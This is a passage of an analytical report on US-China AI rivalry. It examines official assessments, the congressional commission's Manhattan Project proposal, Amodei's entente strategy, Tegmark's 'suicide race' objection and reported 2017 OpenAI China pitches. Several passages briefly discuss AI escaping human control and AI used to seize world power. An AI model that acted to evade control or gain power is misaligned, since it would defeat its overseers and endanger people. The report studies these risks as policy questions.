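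But the agencies had written much the same about hacking and surveillance a year earlier. ODNI released the 2023 edition on 8 March 2023, three months before Altman spoke warmly about cooperation to his audience in Beijing. One of the warnings later became milder. In 2023 analysts wrote that if China feared a major war was imminent, it "almost certainly would consider" aggressive cyberattacks on American infrastructure. In 2024 they wrote that it "would consider" them, and in 2025 that it "could". The 2025 edition was not more reassuring overall, though, because it described real break-ins at American infrastructure and telecommunications companies in more detail. The official case that China was dangerous was already public in 2023, so it can't explain a change of view in 2024.

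### What officials said about the American lead

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, gave the clearest official estimate of America's lead over China. An Atlantic Council memo quotes her telling a defence conference in December 2023 that America led the world in AI and chip design. "We're a couple years ahead of China," she said, adding that the United States could not let China catch up.

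Raimondo's department ran the export controls, so she had reason to say both that the US lead existed and that it needed protecting. Her figure now looks too high, since the lag had fallen to about fourteen months by the following May. But a cabinet member was giving that figure publicly, and it was about the same as Eric Schmidt's estimate before he changed his mind.

Biden's memorandum of October 2024 expressed more concern about the future. It said the United States had benefited from a head start, but that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend amounts on research that American developers could not match without government help. Altman had written something similar in July.

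Most of the memorandum consisted of orders. Biden told departments to make it easier to build data centres and bring in foreign experts, and to use AI more in national security work. He also asked his economic advisers to assess the competitive position of the American AI industry, including the risks to it. Biden was therefore still asking officials for part of the comparison with China after Altman and Amodei had published their own views.

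The Pentagon's December report on the Chinese armed forces mostly covered events of 2023 and early 2024. It described plans for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders process information and choose targets faster. One Chinese concept, multi-domain precision warfare, would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American operations and strike them. These plans are relevant to the danger claim, but they don't show that China was close to the US in frontier models, because an army can gain a great deal from good image recognition without having the most advanced language models.

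Researchers outside government were more willing to say that China was catching up. On 26 August 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, published *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, which argued that Chinese frontier models were closing the performance gap and that China would probably catch up with the United States in time, if not overtake it. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated assessment from a think tank that Schmidt founded, was more cautious and placed Chinese models in competition with "second-tier" American ones.

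Amodei could have read ITIF's report before he published his essay, but Altman's article came out before the report. Even ITIF described the gap as still closing. Neither leader could have found a claim in these official documents that China was near parity in frontier models, and the one official estimate indicated that it was not.

### The Commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The most dramatic proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000. Its twelve members voted unanimously for its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

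The Commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so an AI project with this rating could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of other customers.

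Congress could not tell from the Commission's definition of AGI when the project would have succeeded. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system can meet the first standard by equalling a competent person, while the second is much closer to superintelligence.

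*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, states in its key findings that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while each country had some advantages in data. It describes China as making rapid advances but having "mixed success". The findings mention many government-led and "ostensibly private" Chinese efforts to build advanced models, but they do not mention AGI.

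The Commission's evidence on hardware also suggested a large American lead. It cited an ITIF estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. The Commission thought China was unlikely to catch up in producing high-end AI chips at scale with current technology. It also quoted the China specialists Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who thought that clusters as large as those of OpenAI, Google and Meta were mostly out of reach for Chinese companies.

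The chapter made a better argument for concern about the Chinese military. Military and intelligence uses of AI probably need only a fraction of the computing power the commercial market needs, so a country could be far behind in total compute and still have enough for dangerous weapons. That is a good reason not to take comfort in the American lead, but it doesn't show that China was trying to build AGI.

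The same chapter describes an earlier Chinese crash programme, Project 596, the national effort through which China built its first atomic bomb in 1964. In its findings, the Commission identified no similar project for AGI. The chapter also refers to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The error is small, but it gives some reason to doubt the basis for such an expensive proposal.

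Critics objected on the day of publication that the Commission was calling for a race on very little evidence. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He also argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. The second argument supports the recommendation better because it doesn't depend on China racing towards AGI.

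The Commission's best evidence on AI may have been secret, but there is no public sign that it received a classified briefing on the subject. Government agencies gave the Commission classified briefings, and its report has a classified annex. The covering letter from the Commission's leaders names some of the subjects covered, including Taiwan, Hong Kong, European views of China and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI.

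Some of the public evidence was also old. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission drew on a hearing it held on 1 February 2024, three months before DeepSeek-V2, and published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). In testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one witness reviewed Chinese investment in AI and the institutions behind its commercial development. The Commission's chapter also quotes CSET researchers, who found that most of the state funds meant to steer money into fields such as AI fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management.

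There were also objections to the policy itself. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang both favoured strong competition with China, but in March 2025 they and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that Beijing might sabotage an American Manhattan Project rather than let it succeed. Axios (2025) found that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, so the proposal had a receptive audience in Congress even though the Commission could only advise.

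The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. Other crash programmes that begin because of a supposed race may also continue after evidence shows that there is no race.

### What China's own policy stressed

The Chinese government's main published AI policy in 2024 was about using the technology. In March, Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI+" initiative in his annual report to the legislature. The Commission quotes him as saying the aim was to develop the digital industry, transform traditional industries and bring digital technology into "the real economy". Xi Jinping's slogan of the year, "new quality productive forces", covered AI alongside clean energy and other advanced industries. Party leaders adopted the slogan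 at a meeting that ended a week before Altman's article. They also called for a system to supervise AI safety.

In October 2023, Chinese government departments set a target of raising the country's total computing power by about half, from 197 to 300 exaflops, by 2025. (One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) This total included machines all over the country, not just the large clusters that can train a frontier model, and the government planned a national network to share these machines among many users. The target was evidence of a large industrial policy, but not of a single project to build AGI.

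Some evidence points to official interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second could describe any large language model. The Beijing city government backed research institutes that openly pursued general AI. Zhu Songchun, who heads one of them, proposed in March 2023 that China should treat the field as it had once treated nuclear weapons and satellites. His proposal suggests that he knew of no existing programme of that kind.

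In 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a powerful general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and were not aiming for AGI. He said the military and security agencies also wanted it for their own work. He traced this approach back to the 2017 plan as well as to AI+. His view fits the policies China published in 2024, though official plans are poor evidence of goals a government wants to hide.

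A hidden programme would still have needed chips, and DeepSeek, China's most impressive developer that year, was short of them. If the state was concentrating chips for a race to AGI, it was not doing so at the company most likely to use them well. The evidence available in 2024 suggests that Beijing supported advanced AI and tolerated companies that wanted to build AGI, but had not organised a national race towards it.

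### Briefings, and influence in the other direction

Company leaders may have known things that the public did not. Altman and Amodei met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House in May 2023, and both joined a Homeland Security advisory board on AI in April 2024. Paul Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board shortly before Altman's article, had run the National Security Agency until February 2024. He could not lawfully have shared classified information with colleagues who lacked clearance, but he could have helped them judge how seriously to take Chinese spying.

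Public accounts of these meetings don't describe a briefing on Chinese models, but that is weak evidence that none took place. Secret information would have been least necessary for judging how good those models were, since anyone could download and test Qwen2 or DeepSeek-V2. Officials would have had more to add about theft, smuggled chips or the intentions of Chinese leaders.

Biden's memorandum made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection, and ordered agencies to give developers timely information about threats to their security. This suggests that officials were worried about such operations and thought the existing flow of information was inadequate. Both leaders had already published by then, so the order can't show what they had heard earlier.

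Companies also gave information to the government. On 12 September 2024 Altman and Amodei attended a White House meeting on AI's need for electricity and data centres. Bloomberg reported later that month that OpenAI had given officials a document on the economic and security benefits of data centres using five gigawatts each, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. Helberg, the commissioner who spoke to Reuters about China's race to develop AI, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. The Commission's proposal would have directed public money to companies in the same industry.

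None of this shows that companies wrote the official view, and officials had their own reasons to worry about China. But executives and government bodies had been talking to each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", seven years before the Commission proposed an American one.

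## Dario Amodei's entente strategy and his earlier statements on China

When Altman told officials about a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017, Dario Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI. By October 2024 he headed Anthropic and had published his own plan for keeping democracies ahead. The plan was more specific than Altman's July article, and parts of it predated any Chinese model that could have prompted them.

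### The strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. The entente strategy takes up a few paragraphs of the section on peace and governance, and he called it his "current guess". The strategy concerns what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies that its owner could run. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

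The plan has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, which means building larger models with more chips.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses the resulting lead, "even just a temporary one", to gain robust military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This is the carrot.
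6. Its worst adversaries, now isolated, eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same bargain.

If the entente strategy worked, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei compared offering other countries the benefits of AI to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. But a coalition that kept its AI in its own data centres could cut off a country that broke the agreement, which is hard to do once a reactor has been supplied.

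The last step is the most doubtful. China has nuclear weapons, and its leaders would have to accept permanent inferiority to a coalition that openly hopes their form of government will disappear. Rendall and colleagues worried that under Aschenbrenner's plan, China might start a war before the United States got too far ahead, and that worry applies here too. Amodei himself wrote that the strategy would take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

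Amodei named China only once in the section, when he recalled that American policymakers had wrongly expected free trade to liberalise it. He mentioned no Chinese model or developer.

### Where the name comes from

Amodei wrote in a footnote that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, and that the paper laid out roughly the plan he described. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title.

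The published proposal closest to Amodei's entente strategy may be *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which came out on 4 December. Its four authors included Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. They wanted the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The Hoover Institution edition described a defensive agenda for a whole coalition, since other leaders would put their own countries first, as American leaders would. Amodei went further and wanted a coalition strong enough to make its rivals give up.

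RAND has no single position on the subject. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes a strategy to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy is expressly not intended for winning the race to advanced AI.

The footnote matters to why Amodei wrote as he did, because if American strategists had already drafted the plan, he may have taken its new ideas from them rather than from anything he had learned about Chinese laboratories.

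### What the argument rests on

Amodei stated some of his premises and left others implicit. Only some depend on how good Chinese AI was when he wrote.

| Premise | Does it depend on Chinese capability in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI may arrive within a few years | No |
| AI does not favour democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance | No |
| Autocracies with the most powerful AI would be terrible for the world | No |
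| A clear lead in powerful AI brings military superiority | No |
| Cutting off chips slows rivals a great deal | Yes, on how far they rely on foreign chips and how well they use them |
| The coalition can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one | Yes, on how fast rivals catch up |
| Other countries will accept the coalition's terms | Yes, on whether a rival can offer them something as good |
| The coalition can keep control of its AI while scaling quickly | No |

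Chinese progress weakens the three premises that depend on it. If Chinese developers can build strong models with few chips, cutting off chips achieves less, any lead is shorter, and poor countries have another source of AI. A leader who learned in 2024 that China was catching up therefore had reason both to find the entente urgent and to doubt that it would work. A lag of 14 months would give the coalition over a year to turn its better AI into better armed forces, while a lag of four months would be too short to equip a regiment.

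Amodei could reasonably answer that powerful AI would speed everything up, including military engineering, and that stricter chip controls would lengthen the lag. But these are forecasts about AI and policy, and neither uses Chinese models as evidence for the strategy.

### From Baidu to OpenAI

Amodei worked for Baidu, China's leading search engine, from late 2014 to late 2015, at its Silicon Valley laboratory under the AI researcher Andrew Ng. He was first author of the paper on Deep Speech 2, a system that learned to transcribe both English and Mandarin. The team found that each tenfold increase in training data cut the system's errors by about 40%. Amodei has since said that he first noticed at Baidu how reliably models improve with more data and larger networks.

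In January 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI expressed the observation as a formula. They reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the training compute. Since 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. These reductions added up because the pattern held over many successive tenfold increases, and the lower losses came with new abilities.

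If this formula is right, the developer with more chips should have the better model, other things being equal, and a government that can withhold chips can slow its rivals down. The third step of the entente follows from this, whatever one thinks of Chinese engineers. DeepSeek-V3 later showed how much factors other than the number of chips matter.

Amodei said little in public about China during his years at OpenAI. In July 2017 he gave a long interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. It mainly covered OpenAI's plans, his research on accidents in machine learning, and how listeners could enter the field. He did not make China a theme of the interview, though he may already have been worried about it.

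One premise of the entente does date from this time. In February 2018, Amodei and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and states might abuse AI. They expected AI to improve surveillance and targeted propaganda, and thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called these two uses "major tools in the autocrat's toolkit".

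A report with 26 authors is weak evidence of what any one of them cared about most. Still, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later called the race with China a fiction, was also an author. He and Amodei put their names to the same warning about authoritarian AI, then drew very different conclusions about what the United States should do.

### The statements of 2023 and early 2024

On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. His first recommendation was that the United States "must secure the AI supply chain" to keep its lead and keep the technology away from "bad actors". He said the chain ran from chipmaking equipment through chips to the trained models on the servers of companies like his. When Senator Josh Hawley asked what an invasion of Taiwan would do to AI, Amodei acknowledged that many of the chips came from factories there.

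Fifteen months before the essay, Amodei had already advised Congress to take two steps of the entente, securing the supply chain and keeping key resources from adversaries. His testimony referred to "bad actors", which is vaguer than "adversaries" and could include terrorists, since much of the testimony was about biological weapons. But the export controls on China were only nine months old at the time, so everyone at the hearing would have connected his advice to China.

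Two weeks later, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he worried about human misuse of AI as much as about AI that escapes control. He argued that if a model could take over the world on its own, the few people who learned to control it could use it to take over the world for themselves, so anyone who takes the first danger seriously should take the second just as seriously. He also conceded that a state that made stealing Anthropic's models a top priority would probably succeed.

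This argument covers most of the entente strategy's case about what is at stake. It applies to any small group, including a company or a faction in a democracy, but an autocratic government is an obvious case.

On 12 April 2024, about three weeks before the release of DeepSeek-V2, *The New York Times* published Ezra Klein's interview with Amodei. Klein asked about Anthropic's AI safety levels, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Amodei said that at the fourth level, the company would worry that North Korea, China or Russia could use AI to greatly increase their offensive military power and gain a substantial geopolitical advantage. He thought models might reach that level sometime between 2025 and 2028.

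### What was new in October 2024

The table gives the earliest clear public statement of each element, though an overlooked interview could show that some of the dates should be earlier.

| Element | Earliest clear statement |
|---|---|
| AI strengthens authoritarian surveillance and propaganda | February 2018, as one of 26 authors |
| Secure the supply chain and keep the American lead | July 2023, Senate testimony |
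| Keep the technology from adversaries | July 2023, as "bad actors" |
| People who control powerful AI could seize the world with it | August 2023, Patel interview |
| AI could give China or Russia a military advantage | April 2024, Klein interview |
| Scale quickly as part of a national strategy | October 2024 |
| Seek military superiority for a coalition of democracies | October 2024 |
| Trade the benefits of AI for political support | October 2024 |

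Amodei had fully described the problem as he saw it by April 2024, but his proposed response became much more ambitious in October. He had moved from wanting to protect a lead in AI in 2023 to wanting democracies to use such a lead to reorganise world politics.

Amodei's recommendation to scale quickly is the sharpest departure from what Anthropic, the company he runs, had said before. Eighteen months earlier, in a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations deployed systems they could not trust.

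Chinese progress is a possible reason for this change, because going slowly is riskier when a rival is gaining. But the American lead in Epoch's scores had grown since May, and Amodei gave no sign of thinking that China was close. Anthropic had been at the frontier since Claude 3 in March. A leader who thinks powerful AI could be two years away has a strategic reason to favour speed regardless of Chinese progress, and competing for first place adds a commercial one. The essay doesn't show how much each reason counted.

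### The strategy after 2024

On 6 January 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage", by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields by 2027. They wrote that if the United States and its allies failed to lead, another country, most likely China, could overtake them economically and militarily. They asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the export controls.

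They argued that Huawei's best AI chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that Huawei was struggling to supply even the Chinese market. This was an argument for the controls, because countries that wanted good chips would have to accept American rules. Amodei's most direct public warning about China, made two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, therefore also described Chinese weakness. After R1, he defended the controls again in an essay on DeepSeek.

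The tone had also changed since October. Writing for Trump and his advisers, Amodei and Pottinger put American advantage first and placed much less emphasis on incentives for other countries.

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". That is true of the basic strategy, but Amodei now paid far more attention to what democracies might do with powerful AI at home. According to The Decoder, he drew absolute lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". In 2024 he had asked only for wise decisions. The new limits follow from his August 2023 argument, which applied whether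 or not the small group with the AI was foreign.

Amodei became blunter about autocracies. The Decoder quotes him as supporting the use of AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In 2024 he had written that democracies probably needed only to counter attacks and unblock the flow of information. The aim was not new, though, because even then he had imagined giving every dissident an AI adviser with superhuman skill at toppling dictators.

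Amodei wrote about the coalition again in June 2026, in a policy essay that Anthropic published alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. He wanted democracies to share supply chains, deny them to adversaries and tighten the chip controls. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* interpreted this as an alliance of like-minded countries closed off from the others. If that interpretation is right, he had narrowed his earlier offer to bring in "more and more of the world".

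The Decoder also highlighted Amodei's comparison, in which a country without AI facing one that has it is like medieval swordsmen facing Marines. The comparison fits a rival with no powerful AI, but a rival four months behind has the AI that the leading country had four months earlier.

Anthropic wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI. In a policy paper about competition in 2028, it argued that they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and distillation. It conceded that Chinese developers were close behind the frontier. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts and thought a larger lead would help those talks.

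Amodei's position changed most on the speed of AI development. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that much stronger action on AI might eventually be necessary but should wait for better evidence of imminent danger. He suggested that democracies could use some of the time they gained from chip controls to build AI more carefully. By September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

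### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark replied to the original essay within two days in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He read "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing to build AGI. He argued that if the West raced, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety. He distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

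The argument depends on his claim that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In his view, companies mostly train models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such systems had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He wrote that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because a company with a real one would publish it so that the winner's AI would be under control even if a rival won the race.

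Tegmark wanted countries to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its developers could show it was safe. Regulators already set numerical safety limits for other dangerous technology, such as a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, and could then press other countries to follow.

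An example with invented numbers shows where he and Amodei disagree. A future in which democracies lead and keep control of AI is worth 100, one in which an autocracy leads and keeps control is worth 20, and one in which nobody keeps control is worth 0. If the coalition would win a race 80% of the time and control held, racing would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 on average. If control holds with probability *c*, racing is worth 84*c*.

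If the coalition stops and its rival continues at a slower pace, with a 70% chance of keeping control, the outcome is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both sides halted and still had the benefits of tool AI, the outcome might be worth 70. Racing is therefore better than stopping alone if *c* is above 14/84, or about 17%, but better than a joint halt only if *c* is above 70/84, or about 83%.

Tegmark thinks that *c* is very low under rapid scaling, which makes racing worse than either alternative. Amodei is more optimistic, and in a podcast interview in October 2023 he put the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25%. If that risk came entirely from loss of control, *c* would be between 75 and 90%, and racing would be worth between 63 and 76. On these numbers he would be right to prefer racing to stopping alone. But he would have no clear reason to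 prefer racing to a joint halt, and would have good reason to find out whether a joint halt was possible.

Amodei's best reply starts from his argument to Patel that solving the control problem doesn't make the world safe, because somebody then controls the AI. Tegmark says little about what happens if that somebody is a dictator. Amodei can add that a joint halt needs inspection and trust that do not exist, and that chip controls slow the rival without requiring the coalition to hurry. A coalition with a long lead could stop to fix a dangerous model, which it could not do with a rival close behind.

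That reply defends cutting off chips much better than it defends scaling quickly. It also depends on having a lead long enough to allow a pause for safety. Given China's lag in late 2024, a pause would have used up the lead almost at once, unless the chip controls became more effective. The reply also leaves a gap in the original essay. Amodei introduced the entente with the words "Suppose that everything in the first three sections goes well", describing a future in which AI had turned out to be controllable, but the strategy starts before anyone can know that. He took the danger seriously elsewhere, and in May 2023 had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

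Tegmark also overstated his case. He wrote that an entente "virtually guarantees" a Chinese race, but Beijing had not organised one by 2024, despite two years of export controls and much American talk of winning. This makes a joint halt look more achievable than Amodei assumed, and suggests that the Chinese government did not copy every American move.

### An older conviction and a newer plan

The record suggests that Amodei's strategy came more from an older conviction than from a new assessment of China. In July 2023, when Chinese models were far behind, he already wanted to keep the American lead and protect the supply chain. By April 2024, before the Chinese releases that impressed Schmidt, he had explained why he feared a rival's AI. He cited none of those releases in October, and in January 2025 he was still stressing China's shortage of good chips. He could have written almost all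 of the strategy the same way even if Chinese developers had done badly in 2024.

Amodei's views do seem to have changed, since the military and diplomatic parts of the plan were new, as was his enthusiasm for speed. The most likely causes are a growing belief that powerful AI was near and the ideas of the strategists at RAND. Neither was evidence that China was about to take the lead, and Amodei did not say that China was about to do so.

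Amodei's consistency is some evidence of sincerity, but all his known public statements about keeping an American lead date from after he founded Anthropic, which competes for that lead. He had less to gain from such a claim when he worked at Baidu and OpenAI, but nobody was asking him about China in public then, and what OpenAI's leaders said to one another about it stayed private for years.

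## What private records show about early OpenAI leaders' views of China

Some of those private conversations became public through a lawsuit and a magazine article. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in February 2018, later sued the company, and the case made public years of emails between its founders. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on interviews and internal documents, including memos by Amodei and by Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). Farrow and Marantz tell two stories about China from 2017, and in both OpenAI's leaders were looking for money.

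### The claim to intelligence officials

In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several later meetings. After one of them, he promised to send an official his evidence, but he never did. This account comes from a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

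An official who looked into the claim found no such project. In *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Landymore quotes the official as saying, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the story up, but the quotation doesn't show that. Altman could have partly believed the story and still used it as a pitch.

Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way, so he may have said something milder. On 20 July of that summer, China published a broad industrial plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which would support a milder claim but not the claim that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI. If Altman met the officials after that date, he could have cited the plan, and "I've heard things" would be an odd answer. If he met them earlier, he may have heard that a plan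 was coming.

Altman's choice of audience counts slightly in his favour, because intelligence officials are the people most able to check a story about a secret Chinese programme, and someone inventing one would have reason to avoid them. But if he believed the story, he had strong reasons to tell them where he had heard it. A real programme would have been important news for them, and proof of it would have made his case for funding. He kept making the claim without supporting it, which is easier to explain if he mainly wanted the money.

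The sum was also very large by OpenAI's standards. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI should increase its cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He put the cost at no more than $12 million for equipment, plus $5–6 million to run the cluster over the next year. He thought developers could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. By that estimate, a few billion dollars from the government would have paid for a large part of the hardware needed to build AGI.

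In May 2015, Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He argued that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email is in Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that the court and OpenAI made public. Two years later, Altman used the same comparison and much the same reasoning with US officials, but with China as the rival.

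Altman was already using the argument in the 2017 meetings, seven years before his article in *The Washington Post*, so he cannot have got it from Chinese models released in 2024. The meetings do not show that he believed it. He was asking for money each time we know he made the claim, and he never produced evidence, so the claim's usefulness explains this episode better than an older conviction does. The episode also fits motivated belief, since an ambitious founder could easily persuade himself that a rumour was true if it would help fund his laboratory.

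### The countries plan

In 2017 Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, suggested an international coalition to cooperate on AI safety and avoid an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Brockman reportedly countered that OpenAI could make money by setting rival governments, including China's and Russia's, against each other, possibly by having them bid for its technology.

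According to Hedley, Brockman seemed to reason that this had worked for nuclear weapons, so it might work for AI. Hedley also recalled that the executives did not dispute the premise: AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, and "what if we sold it to Putin?"

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and that this would make refusing to pay "kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

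An example with invented numbers shows how OpenAI would have profited. Two rival governments can each pay OpenAI $1 billion for its technology. If only one pays, it gains an advantage worth $3 billion and the other suffers a $3 billion loss. If both pay, neither gains an advantage. The table shows each government's result in billions of dollars, listing the first government first.

| | Second government pays | Second government refuses |
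|---|---|---|
| First government pays | −1, −1 | +2, −3 |
| First government refuses | −3, +2 | 0, 0 |

Each government does better by paying, whatever its rival does. So both pay and lose $1 billion each, though neither would have lost anything if both had refused. OpenAI collects $2 billion, and it can charge more as the governments' fear of each other grows.

Altman's claim to the intelligence officials would have put the same pressure on the US government alone. If American officials believed that China had started a huge programme, they would have placed themselves in the first column, where refusing to pay would do the most harm. There is no evidence that Altman connected the two ideas, but both relied on the customer fearing China, whether or not OpenAI's leaders did.

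Executives seemed to grow more excited about the countries plan, according to several people involved and documents from the time, and discussed it with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting recalled thinking it was insane. The executives abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. Landymore writes that this took months, but according to the original passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, it happened later the same month. Hedley thought Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of "a war between great powers".

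OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous". It told the magazine that nobody had taken such a plan seriously, and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. OpenAI's description sounds much more like Hedley's proposal than Brockman's. According to Mowshowitz, Brockman's own defence is that he was not serious, which, unlike OpenAI's response, does not recast the plan as a scheme for cooperation. Mowshowitz thinks the reporting is well documented and that the executives were rather serious. He also finds the article mostly fair, though written to make things look suspicious.

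The named witnesses have reasons to be hard on OpenAI. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, and Hedley later campaigned against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. But OpenAI and Brockman have at least as much reason to play the plan down. The witnesses were also describing conversations from almost nine years earlier. Farrow and Marantz have not published the documents that support the witnesses' account, so nobody outside the magazine can check them.

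A version of the story was circulating in June 2024, nearly two years before the investigation. Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI had once planned to start a bidding war for AGI (Al-Sibai, *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*). This makes it less likely that Hedley or Clark invented the story for the magazine. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Aschenbrenner was repeating what others had told him, and they may have been the same people who spoke to *The New Yorker*.

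The emails also show Altman reacting to staff much as Hedley described. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of a new digital currency to raise money. Altman warned Musk that the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and that winning the staff's support was really important. OpenAI dropped that plan too. The email doesn't mention selling AI to governments, but it makes it more plausible that the company's leaders considered a drastic way to raise money and gave it up when employees objected.

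If Brockman meant what he reportedly proposed, the proposal is strong evidence that he had no settled fear of a Chinese lead in 2017. Someone who thought Chinese control of AGI would be a disaster would not invite China to bid for it. He could have intended the Chinese and Russian bids only as a threat to make Washington pay, but such a threat works only if the seller might carry it out. The plan is weaker evidence of Altman's views than of Brockman's, because the published accounts describe Altman giving it up but don't quote him arguing for it.

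### China and Google in the emails

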